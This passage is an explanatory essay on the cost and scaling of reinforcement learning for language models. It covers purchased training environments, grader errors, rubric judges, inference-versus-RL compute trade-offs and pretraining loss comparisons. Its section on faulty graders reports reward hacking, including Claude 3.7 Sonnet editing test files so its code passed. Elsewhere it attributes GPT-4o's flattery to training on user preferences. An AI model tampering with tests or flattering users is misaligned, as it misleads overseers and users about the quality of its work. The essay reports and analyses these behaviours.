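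Private code could add to this supply. SemiAnalysis believes some buyers acquire defunct startups just to turn their repositories into tasks. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, has offered failed or acquired startups up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their code, chats, email and recorded meetings, according to 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026).

Tests are an imperfect way to grade solutions, however. Many solutions can pass the same tests, and an experienced engineer would prefer some to others. A model can also find the original fix if the repository still contains later changes.

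### Environments for sale

Most office work doesn't come with a test suite, so developers buy environments. An environment is simulated software in which a model can act, with tasks and a grader for each. In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a correct one. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task may be low even if the environment is expensive.

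| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the ordinary price |

The first figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, they would cost only a few million dollars or somewhat more in total, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. The other prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

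Tasks are expensive because experts write them. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers who teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a task that takes five hours to write costs $2,000 before anyone checks it. Since chips get cheaper every year and lawyers don't, tasks could take a growing share of the cost of RL unless models write more of them.

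Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue that high prices for tasks make sense. They assume 64 attempts at each task, each using 500,000 tokens, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4. Compute then costs $480 per task for one run, or $2,400 if the task is used five times, so a developer that saved money by buying a $100 task would risk wasting far more on compute. The argument comes from Mechanize, a company that builds expensive tasks, and it uses a retail price for compute. At $3 per chip hour and 30% utilization, the same number of tokens per task would cost about $360 for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Guesses on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, vary even more. One is $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, and a reader replied that this was ten or a hundred times too low.

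The same logic holds at any of these prices, but it justifies expensive tasks only when attempts are long. With 20,000-token attempts, the compute per task costs only about $7, so a $2,000 task isn't worth buying. Developers can use existing problems for short attempts and buy handmade tasks for long ones.

Estimates of what AI labs spend on environments differ widely. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that the company was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected its total to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Fivefold growth from $90 million, the high end of that estimate, would give $450 million, less than half the figure Anthropic reportedly discussed. The higher figure is a plan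 and the lower one an investor's estimate, so neither shows what Anthropic went on to spend. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, enough for a very large training run with long attempts at each task.

Suppliers' revenue is firmer evidence, though it comes from grading and other data as well as environments. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. Its annualized revenue had reached $2 billion by June, double the previous year's level, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). Mercor acquired Deeptune, which builds simulated workplace software, so it can now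 supply both the tasks and the applications they run in.

*Feeding the machine* roughly estimates that spending on all kinds of training data exceeded $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. Chinese developers buy from American suppliers too, and the six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, according to Forbes. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats that figure but cautions that it covers more than environments.

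These are large sums, but compute costs much more. Anthropic alone spent over $4.4 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, about eight times what Mercor earned from all model developers. So money is probably not what keeps developers from buying more tasks.

Quality is a better explanation. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Contractors may hand the job to a chatbot. A researcher complained that everyone has a model throw together a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes similar problems in the Chinese market. An order worth 5 million yuan can pass through so many subcontractors that the last one gets only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Suppliers prepare the first 5% carefully and pad out the rest. In response, buyers have begun testing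 how each supplier's data affects a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help.

### Tasks from models and from users

A language model can write tasks far more cheaply than an expert can, but the answers are harder to get right. If a model writes problems it can't solve reliably, some of the answers it supplies will be wrong.

Software offers a way around this, because it is easier to break a working program than to repair it. SWE-smith, another public collection, starts with code that passes its tests and damages it by using a model to add a subtle error, changing the code mechanically (by removing a loop, for example), reversing an old improvement, or combining several small bugs into a harder one. If at least one test then fails, the damaged program becomes a task. The original code is a known solution, so no expert has to confirm that the task can be solved.

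SemiAnalysis thinks the leading developers probably combine such bugs with real ones from project histories. Planting bugs can produce many tasks from a single repository, but the tasks resemble one another, and fixing planted bugs is only part of a programmer's job. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expect developers to move away from automatically generated tasks for this reason. They have a commercial interest in that prediction because they sell the alternative, but their concern about variety is sound.

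The most realistic tasks come from records of people using software for real work. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have used their customers' records to train competitive models without the resources of a large lab. Google could do something similar with Docs and Sheets, although SemiAnalysis expects internal politics to slow it. In China, a record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500), according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Those prices are close to what American suppliers charge for a handmade task.

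To turn a record of what someone did into a checkable task, the developer must rebuild the software the person was using and decide what counts as success. The data can also be confidential. In March 2026, hackers took an estimated four terabytes from Mercor, including passport scans and records of how its customers train their models. Developers could use existing user ratings to grade the model, but these reward whatever pleases people. Patel and Kourabi attribute GPT-4o's flattering behavior partly to RL on user preferences.

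### What a faulty grader teaches

If a model gets full marks from the grader without doing the task, RL makes that behavior more likely, a problem known as reward hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes edited the test files so that its code would pass. In an older robotics experiment, researchers wanted an arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead.

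Flaws in graders do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task it can't solve. Fifteen fail honestly, and one tampers with the tests and passes. GRPO gives the cheating attempt a score of +3.87 and each honest one −0.26, so the cheat dominates the update. If the model could already solve the task half the time, honest solutions would earn the same reward as the cheat, and the cheat would have less influence. Developers therefore need more reliable graders as training moves to harder tasks. Once every attempt cheats, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from the task.

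Graders also make errors that no model exploits. If a grader accepts a share a of the wrong solutions and rejects a share b of the right ones, the average marks of right and wrong solutions differ by

$$1 - a - b$$

instead of 1. With both error rates at 20%, the difference is 0.6. For a task the model solves half the time, the developer would then need about 2.8 times as many attempts for an equally clear signal. That assumes the errors are random, which is the favorable case. If the grader always rejects a certain kind of correct solution, more attempts only train the model to avoid it.

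Even well-known tasks can have serious faults. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and that 59.4% of 138 problems checked had substantial defects. Those 138 may not be typical of the whole set, but people had already reviewed the benchmark for quality, and most training tasks get less review than that.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the reward and monitoring training. All of this takes skilled labor, and buying more chips can't speed it up.

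### Work that no program can check

A program can't check whether a legal memo is persuasive or a business plan is sensible, but developers can still use RL for such work by having a second model grade attempts against a rubric. An expert writes the rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. The second model, called a judge, awards the points, and the total is the reward.

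OpenAI has used this method to teach models when to refuse requests, and it trained Deep Research, its report-writing system, on a mix of checkable and rubric-graded tasks. Qwen's training covered more than 20 fields and used three kinds of grader: fixed rules, a judge with a reference answer, and a judge without one. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for a set of health questions.

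By 2026, this kind of training had become a significant part of the work. Yann Dubois co-leads an OpenAI team that works on the last stages of training. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he said that o1 and o3 were still mainly optimized for problems with known answers, and that over the following year OpenAI applied the same algorithms to "the messy real world." He credited this with much of the improvement users noticed in GPT-5.5.

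That is evidence that the method works for new kinds of work, but not that skills learned in mathematics transfer to them. Tan and colleagues tested this transfer directly by training models with RL on mathematics problems. The models improved on other mathematics tests, from grade-school exercises to AIME, but only marginally on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. If frontier models behave the same way, developers need separate tasks for each field, and therefore many more tasks in total.

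Frontier training may transfer better because it covers many more fields. Patel and Kourabi mention that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although they say OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. The model combined skills it already had, such as zooming in on an image and running calculations. This is only one example, and it includes no comparison with a model that lacked the training, but it suggests that general habits of work transfer more easily than skill at a particular kind of problem.

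In June 2026, Anthropic and Toby Ord disagreed about how well models will progress on work that can't be checked automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that every capability the company can measure has so far followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. Its main example is the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic staff give Claude, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded at 76% of them in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Ord expects progress on work without an automatic check to level off lower than progress on mathematics and code. His view fits his earlier argument that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth.

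Anthropic's figures count against the idea that RL helps only where a program can grade the result. They are weaker evidence about other professions, because nearly all the work is software engineering or AI research, where code either runs or doesn't, even when the goal is vague. A Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and the company notes that changes in workload can shift the success rates. In another test, Anthropic chose 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. A Claude judge preferred the model's next research step to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. Because of how the moments were chosen, the result doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

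A shared curve also doesn't rule out a lower plateau, because two S-curves can climb at the same speed and level off at different heights. The difference shows only when the lower one begins to flatten. Anthropic says it has not seen any flattening, though it acknowledges that more compute and data might not give models the judgment of a great researcher.

Rubric grading gives a specific reason to expect a lower plateau for uncheckable work. Suppose a judge gives full marks to every attempt at a memo, but a senior lawyer could still rank them. Training on those equal marks can't improve the memos further, even though the lawyer still sees differences in quality. A better judge would raise that limit, and Patel and Kourabi expect reasoning models to become better judges as they improve. Whether the plateau is lower therefore depends partly on whether judges improve as fast as the models they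 grade. A judge that shares the model's blind spots will miss the mistakes they cause, however well it reasons.

Evaluations by human experts avoid that problem. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an expert's without an answer key. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that the graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as the expert's or better about 71% of the time, so if models plateau on this kind of work, the plateau can't be very low. But each GDPval task comes with instructions and the necessary documents, and SemiAnalysis considers the tasks unusually specific. In many jobs, people first have to find out what needs doing, and it can take months to learn whether they chose well.

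## What longer thinking buys and costs

Reasoning training somewhat improves a model's answers at a given length and also teaches it to keep making progress over much longer ones. Longer answers cost more to generate, so if most of the gain depends on length, further RL will also raise running costs.

### Two Claude models at equal length

Ord separated the two effects by comparing a Claude model before and after reasoning training. He assumed that Anthropic had built Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trained model, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using Epoch AI's test data, he plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote per answer. The scores lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the older model's score is a little below that line. That vertical gap is the gain from training at equal answer length. The rest of the improvement came with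 longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on the MATH problems were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Epoch AI's own analysis of these data had attributed about half of the improvement to training, because it compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote about twice as many tokens as the older one, so some of that half also came from longer answers.

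If Anthropic also improved the base model, reasoning training did even less at equal answer length than the table suggests. The 92% for the practice exam is probably too high, since a straight line can't continue past a score of 100%. Ord found that longer answers still accounted for most of the gain when he allowed for a curve.

Without RL, the older model would probably have gained little from writing 30 times as much, so these shares don't mean that RL was unimportant. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train in total than their base models. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining, $1 million on RL and $100 million a year on serving users. If RL makes every answer 30 times as long, it adds 1% to the training cost and $2.9 billion a year to the serving cost.

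### The 10,000-fold estimate

Those figures describe the first step from a conventional model to a reasoning model. To find out what further RL was worth, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, went back to OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one for RL compute and one for inference-time compute. Each covers about a hundredfold range. His estimate goes as follows:

1. A hundredfold rise in inference-time compute took accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold rise.
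2. A hundredfold rise in RL compute took it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold rise.
3. The line for RL is therefore about half as steep, so an equal gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude.
4. Going from 20% to 80% took two orders of magnitude of inference, so it would take four of RL, a factor of 10,000.

In general, let accuracy rise by $b_I$ points for each tenfold increase in inference and by $b_R$ points for each tenfold increase in RL. The increase in RL that matches an x-fold increase in inference is then

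$$x^{\,b_I/b_R}$$

If performance rises twice as steeply with the logarithm of thinking time as with the logarithm of the amount of RL, matching the gain from x times as much thinking takes x² times as much RL. Ten times as much RL would then improve performance about as much as letting the model think 3.2 times as long.

Because the ratio is an exponent, a small error in reading the charts changes the answer a great deal:

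| Ratio of slopes | RL increase that matches 100 times the inference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100× |
| 1.5 | 1,000× |
| 1.82 | 4,300× |
| 2 | 10,000× |
| 2.5 | 100,000× |

The third row uses the accuracies in steps 1 and 2 without rounding the ratio up to 2. Ord's headline figure is therefore accurate only to within perhaps a factor of a few, even if the charts are representative of RL in general.

Ord checked the estimate against OpenAI's chart for o3, where accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows by a factor of 10,000. At that slope, a gain of 60 points takes about 7,400 times as much RL compute. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the RL compute of o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's results, as the estimate predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to match its scores on GPQA Diamond and a software benchmark.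 That would fit another tenfold rise in RL compute, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison isn't an independent test. OpenAI may also have improved its methods and tasks between models, in which case the extra compute alone cut token use by less than a factor of three.

The evidence for the inference slope is stronger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose at about the same rate on the practice AIME, as did those of several OpenAI models on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1. For other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

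The RL slope may be shallow partly because attempts get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. A developer could avoid this loss by keeping attempts short, but the model might then not learn to use longer ones.

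### When another tenfold stops paying

A poor exchange rate matters more once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as it did for Grok 4, because total training compute then rises much faster with each tenfold rise in RL:

| RL compute before the rise, relative to pretraining | Effect of a tenfold rise on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 9.2× |

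Ord estimates that each of these increases cuts the tokens needed by a factor of three. In October 2025 he concluded that RL might grow another tenfold and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling." In a version dated November, he allowed for a further factor of 10 or 100. After that, most gains would have to come from longer thinking, which has recurring costs.

Whether another tenfold pays for itself depends on how heavily people use the model. Let T be the present cost of training, m the multiplier in the table and V what the developer would otherwise spend on serving the model. Cutting tokens by a factor of 3.2 saves 68% of V, so the extra training is worth its price if

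$$0.68\,V > (m - 1)\,T$$

If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $200 million, half of it for RL, increasing RL compute tenfold adds $900 million. That pays off if serving the model would otherwise have cost more than $1.3 billion. A second tenfold increase adds $9 billion and pays off only if serving would otherwise have cost more than $13 billion. Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on serving all its models in the first half of 2026. At that level of use, one tenfold increase could be a good investment and a second would be hard to justify, which is close to Ord's conclusion. Both increases would cost more than these estimates because RL uses chips inefficiently, though growing sales would make the expense easier to recover.

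Ord also extrapolated further. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one from programs that play board games, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring that gives a millionfold rise in RL compute. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size, then running them on five years of the world's electricity. This estimate rests on three rough conversions, each building on the last, and Ord calls it an educated guess. The case against another hundredfold rise doesn't depend on it.

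### Epoch AI's reply

In a reply published in February 2026, Epoch AI agreed with much of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often seems to use compute more efficiently than more RL. RL also makes possible some tasks that the earlier model could not do at any length, but largely by helping the model make good use of longer outputs. Hard tasks often need more steps, and RL does not seem to fit more steps into each token, so each use takes more compute.

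Epoch AI disputed the size of the RL penalty. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute figures OpenAI had removed, and outsiders don't know the details that could affect the slopes. Ord partly addressed this in the November version by including a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms the hundredfold span. But the RL curves still come from one company and one kind of mathematics exam.

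A better training method can also change the slope. Epoch AI cited an experiment in which one RL method raised scores more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the advantage might not last at a larger scale. But if OpenAI doubled its own slope, the increase in RL compute needed to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. OpenAI had little reason to seek such savings while RL was a small part of the cost. Since o3, developers have also put much of their effort into new subjects, and a mathematics chart doesn't show gains there.

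Epoch AI estimates that the running cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall a little more than fivefold over a full year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

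Several improvements contribute to this fall:

- A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, so that each token takes less compute.
- It can train a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.
- Better serving software and newer chips make it cheaper to generate each token.

If costs fall at the fastest rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. At the slowest rate, it costs $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI cautions that very small models may never become capable agents, and that imitation tends to produce models that do unusually well on benchmarks but are brittle.

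Falling costs weaken Ord's argument for anyone who can wait. They weaken it less for a company that wants the best available model to do something new, because the company pays before the price has fallen. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost fell only by a factor of three, so each token from the newer model cost almost three times as much. Some of the fall in cost also comes from better training, including RL, so adding the whole fall to the gains from RL would count some of the same progress twice.

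### Scores that longer thinking alone can't reach

Ord's exchange rate applies only to scores that a model can reach through either more RL or more inference. If a weaker model levels off at 40%, no amount of extra thinking will take it to 60%, so RL that reaches 60% has no equivalent in inference. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, sees some reason to think that this happens often. New models make a particularly large difference when spending is high, reaching scores that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model at any cost.

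*More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports models' scores over a wide range of token budgets instead of a single limit. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

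AISI summarizes these results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. At the frontier it went from roughly 2 hours to 14. METR suggests describing returns of this kind by their elasticity, the change in the logarithm of the result divided by the change in the logarithm of the spending. For the frontier models,

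$$\frac{\log(14/2)}{\log(50/2.5)} \approx 0.65$$

so doubling the tokens lengthened the horizon by a little more than half.

How much longer thinking helps depends on the task. A tenfold larger compute budget raised performance by about 25% on software tasks, but every model AISI tested on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, leveled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model answering a medical question has nothing to test its answer against.

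Longer tasks also need more tokens because there is more to do. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in the cost of compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. A model that uses ten times as many tokens on a job that takes a person ten times as long is no less competitive with the person than before. But if it needs ten times as many tokens to do the same job slightly better, it may soon cost too much to be useful.

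AISI's data suggest that much of the growth in tokens is harmless. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed scaled with the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore took about five to ten times as many tokens. However, individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI's rounded examples imply a steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour.

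### Thinking beyond the lengths used in training

How much longer thinking can help a model also depends on whether it still helps beyond the lengths the model practiced in training. If a developer limits RL attempts to 100,000 tokens, some models would improve with more thinking up to that length and then stop, while others would keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, calls the ability to keep improving past the training length "compute extrapolation".

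Tillman defines the training limit so that a few unusually long attempts don't distort it. Let N be the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use N or less. A model extrapolates if it keeps improving when it spends more than N on a task in use. He describes this ability with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with the trend below it. If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, then performance at a larger amount of compute C is

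$$P(C) = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

For example, a model might score 50% at its training limit of 100,000 tokens, with the curve up to that point predicting 70% at a million. If it scores 60% at a million, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. If its scores stop rising at 2 million tokens, which is 20 times the training limit, the ceiling is 20. A model that gains nothing beyond its training length has a slope of zero.

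According to Tillman, there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate. He thinks developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some fields. Experiments on open models support his claim about early models. *e3* (2025) tested several of them on AIME problems with up to 32,000 tokens, 1.5 to 2 times their training limits, and found virtually no improvement between 16,000 and 32,000. Models trained with RL extrapolated better than those trained only to imitate worked solutions. The paper attributes this largely to the updates that make failed attempts less likely, which encourage the model to try other approaches and write more.

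RL can also take away a model's ability to benefit from longer thinking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes RL on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families with a fixed token limit per attempt. Their AIME accuracy improved near that limit but stopped improving at larger budgets, and a trained model could beat its base model at the training limit yet lose to it when both had more tokens. Much depended on how training scored attempts that ran out of tokens. Marking them as failures rewards finishing early, even on problems where a longer attempt would have succeeded. This saves tokens in everyday use but makes the model worse at long tasks.

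AISI's results are the best sign that frontier models can now benefit from working at greater length than they did in training. Mechanize's founders estimated in August 2025 that the average RL attempt used about 100,000 tokens. At the fivefold yearly growth they cited, the average would have reached around 300,000 by April 2026. Models from that period kept improving up to 50 million tokens, more than 150 times as many. But the longest training attempts may have been far above the average, and developers don't publish their lengths. Some of the gain could also come from trying again after a failure, which helps even a model that can't sustain a longer line of work. The comparison makes extrapolation beyond the training length likely, but it doesn't show how quickly performance improves or where it stops improving.

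Extrapolation, where a model benefits from thinking for longer than it did in training, loosens the link between RL compute and capability. Without extrapolation, a developer that wants a model to make use of 2 million tokens has to train it on attempts about that long. The same number of attempts then takes 20 times the RL compute that attempts of 100,000 tokens would, and at 100 tokens a second each one lasts five and a half hours instead of 17 minutes. A model that can make use of up to 20 times its training length gets some of the benefit of 2 million tokens after training on attempts of 100,000. Its developer could hold RL compute steady while users got better results by spending more per task.

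Tillman expects both the ceiling and the slope to improve as developers get better at managing what a model keeps in its working text and at using teams of agents that share a task. These improvements come mainly from better methods, so they could continue even if RL compute grows more slowly. He expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress. AISI's flat results on medical questions fit that expectation. Extrapolation also makes a model's abilities harder to judge at release, because a test with a small budget may miss what a determined user could get from the model. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, therefore proposes evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute.

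### Whether users' demand competes with training

As models can do more with extra tokens, people will want to buy more of them, and serving those tokens takes chips that could be used to train the next model. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, which would have taken an engineer weeks. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a billion tokens take about 2×10²⁰ FLOP. At 30% utilization, that takes one H100 about 185 hours and costs about $560 at $3 an hour. At 5% utilization, it takes about 1,100 hours and costs $3,300. Both amounts are far more than a $20 monthly subscription but modest compared with several weeks of an engineer's salary.

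A million H100s, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, could complete between 150,000 and 900,000 such jobs a week if they did nothing else. There are millions of professional programmers, so if models became reliable enough at jobs this long, demand from software alone could exceed a leading company's entire capacity.

By mid-2026 demand had not crowded out research at Anthropic, which still spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers. Ord remarks that developers spend more on deployment than on training, which is consistent with this if "training" means only the final runs.

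How long that lasts depends on how fast serving grows. If it takes a share s of a company's compute and grows g-fold in a year while the total grows a-fold, everything else can grow by a factor of

$$\frac{a - s\,g}{1 - s}$$

With a total that grows fourfold and a starting share of one third, the results are:

| Growth of serving in a year | Growth left for research and training |
|---|---|
| 4× | 4× |
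| 6× | 3× |
| 8× | 2× |
| 10× | none |

If the compute used for serving grew moderately faster than total compute, it would slow the growth of RL, but it would have to grow much faster to stop that growth entirely. The public evidence doesn't show which case applies. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would cover tasks becoming five times longer only if the number of tasks stayed about the same. More efficient ways of reaching a given capability reduce the tokens each task needs, while lower prices lead people to run more tasks.

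A company short of chips can also raise prices or limit heavy users before it cuts training, and revenue from serving helps pay for new hardware. RL can share chips with serving more easily than pretraining can, because most of the work in RL is also generating text. The same chips could serve customers during the day and generate training attempts at night, when demand is lower.

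## How much progress came from reasoning training, pretraining and better methods

If reasoning compute has to grow more slowly, the effect on progress depends on how much that compute was contributing. Outsiders had little evidence on this until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published how well each generation of their models predicts text before any RL. Comparing these figures with the finished models' scores roughly separates the contribution of pretraining from that of everything after it.

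The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give the model a text, look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Here T is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the correct token at position t. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its loss is 1.03. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's test text is 0.904, the same as if it had given every correct token a probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

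OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic measures it on different text, so their losses can't be compared. Within one company they can be, and Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on RL. If two of a company's models have the same loss but different scores, the difference must come from later training or from how the models work when someone uses them.

### Models with the same loss

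There are several such pairs. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. The figures come from Kaplan's charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
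| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), or "3.6" | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and o3 adds another 6.5. For comparison, models without reasoning training have gained about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth more than two years of that. GPT-4.5 is a conventional model with much better pretraining, and it beats GPT-4o by 10 points but loses to both reasoning models. A rule that limited pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through, which is one of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a safety limit.

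The figures also support two assumptions behind earlier estimates. SemiAnalysis had reported that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, and the three models have equal losses, as expected if the report is right. Epoch AI and Ord had both assumed that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those two models have the same loss to three decimal places.

But the comparisons don't isolate RL. They put all the changes after pretraining together, and there were at least three:

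- The reasoning models write much longer answers. On three benchmarks, Ord attributed 63% to 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to length, so a good part of its 7.6 points on the index probably has the same source.
- Developers also improve the rest of post-training. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 2.9 points over the June version before Anthropic offered an extended thinking mode at all.
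- Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. This matters little for o1 against GPT-4o, but it makes comparisons between the two companies unreliable.

The table also lacks a version of GPT-4.5 with o1's reasoning training. It includes a weaker base model with and without that training (o1 and GPT-4o), but the stronger base model, GPT-4.5, only without it. If the gains from pretraining and reasoning training added up, the missing model would score about 152.5. If RL works better on a stronger base, as it did in the chess experiments, the model would score higher. Some of the gain would then need both stages, so dividing the credit between them would be partly arbitrary.

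The chief scientists of the two companies emphasize different parts of this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that later methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Kaplan stresses how much of a model's ability the loss doesn't measure. Both can be right about o1. It could not have reasoned well without GPT-4o's pretraining, but it gained 15.5 points without any improvement to that pretraining.

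Their disagreement matters more for the next models than for o1. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear to what extent further gains from post-training require better base models. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human. If that is true, RL and related methods can still improve today's base models a lot, and the limit on how far those methods can grow would matter more.

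### Nine times the pretraining compute

A year before the loss data came out, Epoch AI had tried to express the value of reasoning training as an amount of pretraining. It asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

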